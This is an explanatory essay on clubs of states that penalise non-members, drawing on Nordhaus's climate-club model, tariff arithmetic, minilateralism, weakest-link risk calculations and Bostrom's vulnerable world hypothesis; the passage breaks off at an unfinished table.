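# Clubs of states that impose rules on non-members

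## What these clubs are and why states form them

In international politics, a club is a small group of states that agree on a rule and reward those who join or penalise those who stay out. Members may put a tariff on an outsider's goods, refuse to sell it something it needs, or bar it from using their banks. In February 2026 the US vice-president, JD Vance, proposed a Western trading bloc for critical minerals that would regulate prices to raise production and reduce the West's dependence on China. Payne and Scheyder (2026) reported in *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces skeptical G7, divided industry* that by mid-June the negotiations were running into difficulty over what the plan would cost and who would govern it. If the bloc forms, a handful of governments will have set terms that many other countries must take into account when they trade.

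### Consent and free-riding

States form clubs because international law gives them no direct way to bind other states without their consent. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state that has not consented to it, and Article 35 requires an outside state to accept any duty expressly and in writing. Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to become customary law and so bind states that never signed the treaty. Article 52 voids any treaty that a state concluded because others threatened or used force against it in breach of the UN Charter.

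However, Article 52 does not mention tariffs or embargoes, so on the convention's wording, a government that signs to spare its exporters a duty has still consented. A state also needs no outsider's consent to tax imports or license exports at its own border, though its trade agreements may limit what it can do. Clubs use these measures to put pressure on outsiders while leaving them legally free to refuse, which raises the objection that clubs rule people who had no vote.

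The consent rule does little harm when a treaty benefits only those who sign it, but it causes trouble with global public goods, whose benefits reach everyone whether they helped or not. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes abroad. This gives countries a reason to free-ride, or rely on the efforts of others. Nordhaus (2015) models this problem in *Climate Clubs*, assuming that each country's share of climate damage equals its share of world output. A government that considers only its own citizens will cut emissions until avoiding another tonne of carbon dioxide would cost more than the damage that tonne does to its own country. A country with a fifth of world output therefore acts as if the global damage were a fifth of what it is. If ten countries of equal size all do this, the world makes a tenth of the effort that would serve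 it best. For the actual spread of national incomes, Nordhaus puts the figure at about 12%.

In Nordhaus's model, a voluntary treaty among identical countries stops growing at two or three members. Suppose that a country acting alone makes a cut that brings one unit of benefit to every country and costs the country itself half a unit, and that costs rise with the square of the cut. If two countries join forces, each counts the other's benefit as well as its own, and so cuts twice as much. Each gains four units and bears costs of two, for a net gain of two. Leaving would reduce that to 1.5, so both stay. Four countries would each cut four times as much, gain sixteen units and bear costs of eight, for a net gain of eight. But a country that left the four would have a net gain of 9.5, with nine units from the remaining three countries' cuts and a net half unit from its own smaller cut, so it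 would leave.

Coalitions for public goods turn out either small or shallow, which Nordhaus calls the small coalition paradox. In the model, ten identical countries would settle into five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient carbon price. The model assumes that governments maximise only national welfare, while real governments have other aims too. Still, the record of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, fits it rather well. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, the protocol as first designed would have covered 63% of the world's 1990 emissions. The United States withdrew in 2001, no middle-income or developing country joined the commitments, and by 2012 coverage had fallen to barely a fifth.

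Penalties that stay within the subject of a treaty do not help much. In a climate treaty, members who respond to a defector by emitting more also harm one another. This explains the interest in what Nordhaus calls external penalties, which members impose through some other relationship with the defector. Members of a treaty to protect whales, for instance, might put a duty on related products from a country that keeps hunting. The duty is unrelated to the benefits of living whales, so it changes the hunting country's incentives. Nordhaus cites a review of existing treaties by the economist Scott Barrett, who found that very few had pushed countries well beyond what they would have done anyway, and that those few included external penalties.

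### Two kinds of club

The word "club" entered this debate from economics. In a 1965 paper James Buchanan built a theory of shared ownership on examples such as swimming pools, which rich families own privately and poorer communities run together. Many people can use a club good of this sort at once, but its owners can exclude anyone who has not paid. Members share the cost, and they admit newcomers as long as another contribution outweighs the extra crowding. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, traces the idea to Buchanan's dislike of coercion. Buchanan thought that people in small groups would often cooperate without being forced, because each adapts to what the others do. In large groups, he thought, each person takes the others' behavior as given and refuses to pay, and there he accepted that some state intervention was inevitable.

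A swimming club loses nothing when people do not join, and beyond a certain size its members would rather they stayed away. Members of a climate club want others to join, because every outsider who adopts the rule adds to the benefit they all share. But a stabler climate benefits everyone, whether or not they contribute, so members cannot withhold it from outsiders and must withhold something else. The term "club" comes from Buchanan, but his premise that people pay willingly does not apply here, at least to outsiders.

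In practice the two kinds overlap, because a tariff cut for members puts everyone else at a disadvantage. The magazine *Issues in Science and Technology* defines a sanction as the withdrawal, or threatened withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relationships. The word "customary" suggests a workable dividing line. A club penalises outsiders if they lose some of the access they had before it existed; otherwise, its members are only sharing benefits among themselves.

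Nordhaus lists four conditions for a club to succeed. There must be something worth sharing, each member must gain from the arrangement after paying its dues, members must be able to exclude or penalise non-members at low cost to themselves, and no member should want to leave. The third condition most distinguishes penalising clubs from other arrangements. States face no penalty for staying out of an ordinary open treaty, but a treaty that adds trade penalties against non-parties works as a club, however many states have signed it. NATO, which Nordhaus counts as a club, gives its members security in return for defence spending, but its members do not impose tariffs on neutral countries for having small armies.

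A dominant power can impose terms on other states without forming a club. China's restrictions on mineral exports have disrupted both Pentagon and commercial supply chains, and a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping made no headway on them, according to Fulco, in *US Grapples With China-Linked Critical Minerals Shortfall Left Unresolved By Trump-Xi Summit*. One government imposed those restrictions and can quickly reverse them. A club is harder to run because several governments have to coordinate, but it can combine markets or technologies that no single member controls. A world government would not have to rely on a dominant power or a club, because it could pass a law by majority and enforce it on the minority. No institution has that power today over climate, weapons or anything else.

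### What the outsider loses

Most proposals for climate clubs begin with access to markets. Members tax or ban imports from non-members, whose firms then lose sales or have to cut their prices. Customs officers already inspect and tax goods at the border, so the club needs little new administration. Nordhaus would apply one percentage rate to everything a non-member sells to members, while the European Union's carbon border charge depends on the emissions from producing particular goods. Most sanctions hurt the states that impose them as well as the target, but a large importer can gain from a modest tariff because foreign sellers absorb part of it. Tariffs put little pressure on countries that sell little to the members.

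A club can also restrict access to supplies. It withholds something the outsider wants to buy, such as fuel, machinery, a component or technical knowledge, and the outsider has to do without until it finds another seller or learns to make it. Licensing offices in the member states decide which exports may go ahead, and the exporting firms carry out the refusals, so members lose revenue from the first day. Each member is also tempted to sell quietly to the customer its partners have turned away, and one large producer outside the club can undo the whole effort.

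An outsider cut off from finance and services may still have goods to sell and buyers who want them, but be unable to receive payment, insure the cargo or borrow. Private companies do most of the excluding. Governments forbid banks and insurers to deal with a target, or merely publish a list of risky places, as the Financial Action Task Force does in its work against money laundering, and the companies cut their ties to protect themselves. This kind of exclusion has a wide reach because so much trade passes through a few banks and currencies, which also means that control over it rests with the few states where those banks are based.

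### The case for small groups, and the doubts

Political scientists call cooperation in small, purpose-built groups "minilateralism", a word that Miles Kahler coined in 1992 and the journalist Moisés Naím later popularized. States form these groups for largely practical reasons. The United Nations has grown from 50 members in 1945 to more than 190, and when a large body decides by consensus, any member can hold up the rest. A small group can leave out likely objectors, move quickly and take on one piece of a problem at a time. It can also bring together most of the relevant capability. For example, the Major Economies Forum, with seventeen members, was meant to unite the largest emitters of greenhouse gases.

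Patrick argues in *The New "New Multilateralism"* (2015) that a coalition is also more likely to keep its original purpose if a few like-minded states set its norms before others join than if it bargains with everybody at the start. The United States and a handful of like-minded countries took this approach in 2003 when they launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. They agreed on the norms first, then opened the initiative to any country that would endorse them.

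But Patrick found little concrete evidence that informal groups did better than formal organisations, and the Major Economies Forum had produced little more than its chair's summaries of its discussions. Small numbers make it easier for governments to talk, but help less when governments want different things. It is unclear how far this counts against clubs with penalties, because most of the groups Patrick examined were voluntary and had no means of enforcement. RIFS (2026), a sustainability research institute in Potsdam, says today's climate clubs appeal to governments because they are voluntary and rarely conflict with domestic priorities, but seem unlikely to deliver rapid decarbonisation.

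Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, writing in *Climate Policy*, judge that clubs with benefits and sanctions face the highest hurdles of any type, and that their promise to solve the free-riding problem remains untested. Nordhaus recommends this design, but in climate policy it has been studied mostly in theory and hardly been tried. Evidence that penalties change outsiders' behaviour therefore has to come mainly from other fields.

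Patrick also worries about how small groups affect everyone else. States that dislike one forum can go to another or found their own. When China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015, the United States tried to stop Britain, Germany, France and Italy from joining as founding members, but all four did. More such episodes could split the world into competing blocs. Exclusive groups also tend to serve their strongest members, and outsiders have few ways to hold them to account. The recent rush for minerals partly supports this concern. In *Critical minerals agreements*, Cotula, Bulman and colleagues (2026) counted 114 agreements concluded since 2021 and examined 29 of them closely. They warn that such deals may put secure supplies for large economies ahead of development in the countries that do the mining.

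Admission is a subtler problem, and perhaps a more damaging one for a club that penalises non-members. In *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis (2025) draws on an analysis of more than 200 multilateral economic organisations. Geopolitical alignment, measured by alliances or similar voting in the UN, predicts membership better than a country's economic policies or the quality of its government. Founders often keep the entry rules vague so that they can admit friends easily and ask more of rivals. Japan and South Korea entered the postwar trade system as Cold War allies, while China and the Soviet Union stayed outside for over fifty years.

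An organisation that exists to share benefits can tolerate such favouritism, but it undermines a club that penalises non-members. A rival that expects to pay the tariff either way has no reason to adopt the club's rule. Founders therefore need entry terms that an unfriendly state could meet and could trust them to honour. They should also choose their first partners carefully, since Davis finds that expulsion is rare.

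Allen and Yuen (2026), who looked at climate change and nuclear non-proliferation in *Minilateralism*, expect small groups to complement formal organisations for now rather than replace them. For example, governments created the Financial Action Task Force out of frustration with the existing bodies, but its standards later became part of the International Monetary Fund's work and of Security Council resolutions.

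### Where a designer has to begin

Anyone designing a club, or judging a proposal for one, faces a series of decisions, each of which narrows the next. The first is how much non-compliance the world can tolerate, which depends more on the danger than on diplomacy. If most of the benefit arrives when most countries comply, as with emissions, a club can start modestly and press the remaining countries to comply later. But a club that covers nine-tenths of the world may still fail if a single violator can undo everyone else's restraint.

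The answer determines who must obey, and so which states the founders need. What the founders buy, make or control then determines how they can put pressure on outsiders. A group of large importers can use tariffs, while a group that makes a scarce component can withhold it. The founders can sensibly decide how large the penalty must be only after settling these points, because it has to outweigh what a particular outsider gains by staying out, and members have to be willing to keep imposing it. Outsiders will respond by retaliating, evading the rule or building a rival club, and the founders need a plan for each. They also have to ask whether a government that gives in can make its own firms and citizens comply, which theories of states tend to overlook.

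## Working out how much non-compliance the risk can tolerate

The share of the world that a club must cover depends on how the conduct of separate actors combines into a result for everyone.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, and under the best-shot rule, as much as the largest contributor provides. Kovenock and Roberson retell Hirshleifer's example of the weakest link, a circular island whose inhabitants each build a stretch of dike. The lowest stretch determines how well the whole island withstands a flood.

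In *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article for Resources, the economist Scott Barrett applies the same division to global problems. Limiting climate change depends on summed effort, because the atmosphere responds to total emissions, whoever produces them. When Barrett wrote, neither the United States nor China accounted for more than a quarter of the problem. A climate club should therefore measure its coverage by tonnes of emissions rather than by number of countries, and it has no particular threshold to reach. Covering 70% of emissions secures roughly 70% of the benefit of covering them all, though probably somewhat less because carbon-intensive industries may move to countries outside the club.

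Barrett's example of a single best effort is an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 25 years. One country could deflect it for everybody, so only one capable state needs to act and nobody has to penalise the rest. Barrett is confident that someone would pay. Hirshleifer's theory gives less cause for optimism about such "best-shot" goods in general, because each possible provider can wait for another to act. The two views are compatible if a country's decision depends on how much it stands to lose. A country facing extinction gains more than the whole cost of the project, while one facing a modest loss may well wait.

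Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem because every country had to eliminate the disease. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still be circulating. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox after that. Polio has survived in places such as the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan for similar reasons. A tariff would not have helped in any of these places, because their governments lacked control more than willingness.

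Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be mildest in weakest-link problems, since a person who neglects their stretch of a shared dike gets flooded along with everyone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules and strongly confirmed the theory. A club of states may therefore need assurance and technical help more than penalties, but only if all its members want the same protection.

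Some people may want restraint on dangerous technologies to fail, and one of them is often enough. After failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, the IRA declared, "We only have to be lucky once." Where a single actor can do the damage, restraint is a weakest-link problem for everyone else. Sandler (2023) lists several intermediate cases, including thresholds, where the benefit arrives only once total effort passes a certain level, and "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contributions matter most but larger ones still help.

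### The danger that remains when most actors comply

Suppose that N actors can each cause a catastrophe, that each has the same probability p of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that one particular actor refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses this reasoning to estimate how long a civilisation can survive once many people are able to end it. If each of N actors has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ny), and the chance of a catastrophe reaches 50% after about 0.7/(N × p) years. The table applies both formulas with p = 0.1%, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

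| Capable actors | Share restrained | Actors left | Chance of catastrophe per year | Time until a catastrophe is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 70% | 300 | 26% | 2.3 years |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 1% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1,000 | 63% | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 10 | 1% | 69 years |

A club that restrains 700 of a thousand actors leaves a one-in-four chance of catastrophe every year. It has to restrain 990 of them to bring the annual risk down to 1%, which still adds up to almost 10% over a decade. If the technology then becomes cheap enough for 100,000 actors to use, restraining 99% of them leaves 1,000 unrestrained, so the risk is the same as before the club existed.

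A designer should look at how many actors remain free, because the percentage covered is a poor guide to the risk. For small risks, the number that can remain free is roughly the yearly risk the world will accept divided by p, the yearly risk each free actor poses. If the world accepts 1% and p is 0.1%, ten actors can remain free, whether there are a thousand in total or a hundred thousand.

Partial coverage can work even when one violator is enough to cause the catastrophe. If only ten states have the capability and p is 0.1%, the yearly risk starts at about 1%, and restraining seven of them cuts it to 0.3%. Covering 70% of the states removes about 70% of the danger, much as it would in a summed problem. Partial coverage helps much less when N × p approaches or exceeds one. At the same p, a hundred thousand unrestrained actors would make about a hundred catastrophic attempts a year, and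 a club that prevented seventy of them would barely change the chance of a catastrophe.

Falling costs push N × p upwards. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts N, the number of actors able to end civilisation, at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how many people might be able to use a future genetic technique, he counted the names on scientific publications about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found more than 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of them on five or more publications. These are upper limits, since some people publish under several names and far fewer engineer organisms. If a few innovations gave 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of using them, the risk would reach 1% in ten years. If a million hospital staff routinely engineered viruses, keeping the risk below 1% in ten years would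 require p to be below one in a billion per year.

A club's protection also weakens as more actors gain the capability. Ten unrestrained actors, each with a 0.1% annual chance of causing a disaster, give a median wait of 69 years before one occurs. If their number grows by 10% a year, the wait falls to about 21 years by Sotos's formula for steady growth. A club should therefore base its target on the number of capable actors it expects at the end of its planning period.

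### How far to trust the arithmetic

Real actors are not independent, because a published method or a widely reported attack can prompt several attempts at once. If attempts cluster this way, the formula overstates the chance of a catastrophe in any given year. In the extreme case, where a thousand actors either all strike or all refrain, the yearly chance is 0.1% rather than 63%.

Actors also differ in their value of p. Most people with a dangerous skill have no wish to hurt anyone, but a few may have acquired it for that purpose. Sotos notes that, for a given average, such differences make survival less likely. If one actor in a thousand is certain to strike and the other 999 never would, the average is 0.1%, but catastrophe is certain. A club gains nothing by restraining the 999, and those who comply most readily are probably the least dangerous. It could therefore restrain 99% of actors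 and remove much less than 99% of the danger. With good screening, however, it could remove a larger share of the danger than the share of actors it restrains.

People who mean well can also do harm by misjudging a risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the same formula for actors who all want the common good but estimate the value of a step separately, with random errors. In one of their examples, any of the twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, and one goes ahead although the other nineteen decide against it. If the true harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, each actor has about a 16% chance of mistaking it for a benefit. The chance that at least one proceeds is then about half with four actors and about 97% with twenty.

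*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that sensible actors would not behave so naively. An actor's choice matters only if nobody else has gone ahead, and the others' restraint is evidence that the step is a bad idea. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend this caution, though they doubt how often people could do the calculation in practice. A club might reduce careless harm with fairly little effort by getting its members to consult one another before they act.

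Deterrence lowers p directly. Cutting p to a tenth of its value has the same effect as restraining nine actors in ten. With a thousand actors, either measure brings the yearly chance from 63% to just under 10%. Deterrence should work best on governments and firms, which have a lot to lose, and worst on people who are prepared to die.

Defences also change the result. The formula treats every attempt as a catastrophe, so Sotos counts only actors whose attack would get past the available defences, and an effective vaccine could therefore reduce N considerably. But someone has to detect the attack, identify the agent, develop a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. A different pathogen might then require a different remedy.

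A club that cannot make the world permanently safe may still gain time to develop a defence. In the example above, restraining 70% of a thousand actors lengthens the median wait from eight months to 2.3 years, which helps a great deal if a defence is a year away but not much if it is twenty years away. Sotos suggests a stricter test, which is whether a defence would be ready before the accumulated risk reaches 1%. With ten actors unrestrained, the risk reaches that level in only one year.

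Work on AI raises the same concern. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that the world might prevent catastrophic misuse for a while and still suffer it later, when the technology, institutions or actors have changed. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, predicts that compulsory testing and controls on computing power would reduce extreme risks, but that a material risk would remain as models spread.

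### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most sweeping argument against partial coverage in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and some grey, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

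The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups in their territory from doing something highly illegal. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no punishment would deter, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

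Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single bomber could end civilisation, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city. How many failures the world can survive depends on the damage each one does. Most cities might escape if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, some group would probably destroy civilisation within a few years. He contrasts this with a much worse version of global warming, in which authorities could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few evaders. For the pathogen, he considers it unacceptable for even one state to be unable to control its citizens.

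Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon will let an ordinary person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be attackers helps only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one.

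If Bostrom is right, a club that persuaded every government to adopt its rule would have solved only part of the problem, because each government would still have to stop every dangerous person on its territory. His most extreme remedy is to fit everyone with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the danger of tyranny. He treats his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

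The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the trend behind worries about such scenarios. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He also warns that extreme cases make bad policy. His demand for data is reasonable, and Sotos's count of authors does not meet that demand because it measures skill rather than harm. But a record of past attacks is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has invented yet, so the objection weakens the case for drastic measures now more than the hypothesis itself.

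In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to treating invention as a random draw, because researchers could map how technologies depend on one another, find the dangerous branches in advance and perhaps leave them unexplored. He also argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size, because totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. His example is Ye Wenjie, a physicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards kill her father. Heavy surveillance could therefore create some of the people it was meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for how large this effect is, but it is plausible that surveillance would have some effect in this direction.

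Other critics focus on the remedy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign that uncritical thinking about security may lead to surveillance and policing of the whole planet. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* grants that Bostrom offers only one consideration among several, but disputes even his narrower claim about mass surveillance.

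A club deals with a particular technology at a particular stage, so its designer does not have to settle the general hypothesis that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom expects some dangerous techniques to require specialised equipment and training for several years after their discovery. During that period, the people able to use them might all work in a few kinds of laboratory, where screening could reduce the risk appreciably. A map of the sort Ćirković proposes would help a club act in those years, before it has to deal with the general public.

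### A checklist for classifying a risk

1. Ask what one more violation would do. If it makes the outcome slightly worse, measure coverage as a share of the total activity. If it could ruin the outcome for everyone, count the actors who remain free. If one state could solve the problem alone, look for a way to pay for the work instead of a way to penalise outsiders.
2. Count the actors who could cause the harm today, and estimate how many there will be when the club's planning period ends.
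3. Find out why they might fail to comply. A government without control of its territory needs help, a careless laboratory needs advice and inspection, and someone who wants a catastrophe has to be physically prevented from causing one.
4. Divide the yearly risk that the world would accept by p to find how many actors can remain free. Since p is largely guesswork, repeat the sum with values ten times higher and ten times lower.
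5. Estimate when a defence could be ready and in use, and compare that with the time the club would buy.
6. If fewer than one actor can safely remain free, plan for complete coverage, including the firms and individuals inside each complying state, or look for something other than a club.

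## Choosing the founders and setting a trade penalty

A tariff induces a non-member to follow the club's rule only if the non-member sells enough to the founders and paying the tariff would cost it more than complying. The choice of founders, the size of the penalty and the strictness of the rule therefore depend on one another. Economists have studied this mainly for climate policy, using models that build on one Nordhaus published in 2015.

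### What a country does on its own

Nordhaus takes a country's welfare to be its output, less what it spends on cutting emissions, less the climate damage it suffers. For country i,

W_i = θ_i Q − α μ_i² θ_i Q − γ θ_i E.

Here Q is world output and θ_i is the country's share of it, so the first term is national output. The second term is the cost of cutting emissions, where μ_i is the fraction of its emissions that the country cuts and α measures how expensive that is. Because the formula squares the fraction, halving emissions costs four times as much as cutting them by a quarter. In the third term, E is total world emissions and γ is the harm that one more tonne does to the whole world. The country bears only the share θ_i of that harm.

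A government controls only its own μ_i. It keeps cutting emissions until cutting the next tonne would cost θ_i × γ, the harm that tonne does at home. That amount is its carbon price. With γ at $25, the United States bears about $4 of the harm from each tonne, so a US government acting alone stops at a price of $4 and ignores the $21 of harm to other countries. If countries' prices are weighted by size, the world average is γ times the sum of the squared shares, which is where Nordhaus's figure of roughly 12% of γ comes from.

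### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Countries in a club act like one larger country. They set a price on emissions equal to the total harm that a tonne does to all members. Each new member raises that price, which helps everyone but also makes leaving more tempting.

Among identical countries, a member gains by leaving if the coalition has more than three members. If a lone country's emissions cut is worth one unit to every country and costs it half a unit, each member of a coalition of m countries receives m² units of benefit at a cost of half that, for a net gain of m²/2. A member that leaves has a net gain of (m − 1)² + 1/2, from the others' cuts and its own small one. With three members, staying and leaving are both worth 4.5. Greater climate damage does not change the three-member limit, because it raises the value of staying and of leaving in the same proportion.

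Nordhaus also ran his full model starting with a coalition of the Kyoto Protocol's original members and no penalty for leaving. In every simulation the coalition fell apart, and each country ended up doing only what it would have done alone.

Bargaining over side payments to reluctant members can break up a coalition. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 units equally, and a majority can change the division. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then offer one of them more. A new majority can overturn any division in this way. Nordhaus therefore prefers a rule with a single number, the same carbon price for all members, and would exempt only countries below some level of income per person.

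### Internal and external penalties

Because governments deal with one another repeatedly, they could in theory enforce a treaty by retaliating in kind against each breach. Nordhaus calls such a penalty internal, because it draws only on the costs and benefits of the treaty. Under tit-for-tat, members emit more after one of them has done so. Under a "grim" strategy, they dissolve the agreement as soon as anyone breaks it. Both responses hurt loyal members as well as the defector, and the threat is hard to believe when the defector is small, because few governments would give up a working climate treaty over one minor emitter's missed target.

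An external penalty such as a tariff avoids this problem because members can impose it on one country while still cooperating with the rest.

A small tariff can even profit the country that imposes it. Suppose that a large importer puts a 4% duty on a product that sold for $100, and that foreign sellers cut their price to $98 to keep their customers. Buyers now pay $101.92, of which $3.92 goes to the importer's treasury. Buyers pay $1.92 more than before, so the country gains $2 overall on each item. But it also loses some purchases that were worth making at the old price. That loss grows roughly with the square of the tariff, while the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so a high enough tariff produces a net loss. Small importers cannot profit this way because foreign sellers need not lower their prices for them. Many other sanctions cost the country imposing them money from the start.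 Nordhaus's example is European action against Russian energy companies, which raises energy prices in Europe.

The profit also depends on the outsider not retaliating with its own tariffs. Nordhaus assumes that governments would amend trade law to allow the penalty and forbid retaliation.

He considered taxing imports according to their carbon content, but found that this gave countries little reason to join. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon duty would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. A flat percentage tariff on all imported goods is cruder, but the penalty is fairly close to the harm a country does by staying out. If the United States stayed out of a club with a $25 carbon price, it would emit about 800 million tonnes more each year and do $16 billion of damage abroad. A 2% tariff from every other region would cost it $10 billion. Across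 all 15 regions in the model, the penalties for staying out add up to $102 billion and the damage to $124 billion.

### The American decision in numbers

Nordhaus examines in detail a case in which all the other high-income countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States has to decide whether to join. The table gives the gains and losses for the United States in billions of dollars a year.

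| | Cost of cutting emissions | Climate damage avoided | Effect of tariffs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff, US joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| No tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | 0 | +7.0 |
| 4% tariff, US joins | −11.9 | +10.7 | +36.7 | +35.5 |
| 4% tariff, US stays out | −0.3 | +7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

Without a tariff, joining costs the United States a net $8.2 billion a year, because it would spend $11.6 billion more on cutting emissions and avoid only $3.4 billion more in damage at home. It gets most of the benefit of the other members' cuts whether or not it joins. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, joining leaves it $44.1 billion better off than staying out.

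Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by taxing the countries still outside. This gain shrinks as those countries join, and disappears once they all have. The rest is the $15.6 billion penalty that the United States would avoid. Here the penalty alone is enough to justify joining, since it exceeds the $8.2 billion cost by $7.4 billion. A designer should check whether this is true for any outsider, because a club that relies on tariff income becomes less attractive as more countries join.

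### How strict the rule can be

To see which rules would attract members, Nordhaus tested all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from zero to 10%. In each case, he assumed that the carbon price equalled the harm from a tonne of emissions. The club's terms are fixed in advance, and each region can only accept or reject them.

With 15 regions there are 32,768 possible memberships. Nordhaus started with one of them, picked some regions at random and switched them in or out. He kept the change if every region that switched was better off, and repeated this until he could find no further improvement. The resulting membership is stable against groups of regions moving together as well as against single departures.

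| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Result with tariffs of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Almost all regions join even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | All regions join at tariffs of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | The club secures over 90% of the possible gain at 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | The club achieves little except at the highest tariffs, and some regions always stay out |

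At a zero tariff, no region joined at any price. Six of the 44 combinations of price and tariff never produced a stable membership. With a $50 price and a 2% tariff, for instance, the membership kept changing among a few small groups that averaged about three members.

The failure at $100 follows from the welfare equation. When a tonne of emissions does $25 of harm, a country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would choose a carbon price of $2.50 by itself, so the club asks it to add $22.50. When the harm is $100, the country would choose $10 and the club asks it to add $90. Because costs rise with the square of the emissions cut, quadrupling the price makes joining about sixteen times as costly, even after counting the country's own benefit, while the loss from the tariff does not increase.

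An overambitious rule also weakens the penalty for staying out, because more countries refuse to join. Those countries do not tax each other's goods for refusing, so each outsider faces the penalty in fewer markets and has less reason to join. At middling tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50.

Regions differ widely in how readily they join in response to a tariff. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the European Union in 83%, against 53% for India and 45% for South Africa. Countries join readily if they trade a lot, suffer heavily from climate change and emit little for each dollar of output. South Africa's economy depends so heavily on carbon that it loses either way, from expensive cuts or from tariffs. If a tonne of emissions does $25 of harm, South Africa would prefer a common carbon price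 of $9, the United States $28 and the European Union $38. Even so, every region would prefer a moderate common price to no cooperation.

### When outsiders can retaliate

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allow outsiders to retaliate against the tariff, whereas Nordhaus assumes they accept it. Their model divides the world into 19 countries and regions and its economy into 18 industries, and uses trade and emissions data for 2014. They put the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $156.

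A border tax can charge for the carbon in imports without rewarding countries for joining a club. If every government set the carbon price that suited its own country, world emissions would fall by 5.4%. The best possible border taxes would cut the remaining emissions by 1.3%, whereas a worldwide carbon price of $156 would cut them by 37.6%. Border taxes would therefore achieve only 3.4% of the further reduction possible with a worldwide price.

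These taxes are weak partly because industries that trade little across borders produce more than 80% of the world's industrial emissions. A tax based on an industry's national average also gives a single firm no reason to cut its emissions, because one firm can hardly change the average. And when the countries that pay these taxes burn less fuel, the world price of fuel falls and other countries burn more.

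Similar taxes achieve far more when used as a threat. In the club version, the founders adopt a carbon price, trade freely with fellow members and charge outsiders whatever trade taxes profit the members most. For most goods these taxes are between 12% and 26%, with a median of 17%. Outsiders retaliate with the taxes that profit them most. Each country then compares the cost of the carbon price with the cost of a trade war against the whole club. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

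| Founders | Highest carbon price that everyone accepts | Cut in world emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
|---|---|---|---|
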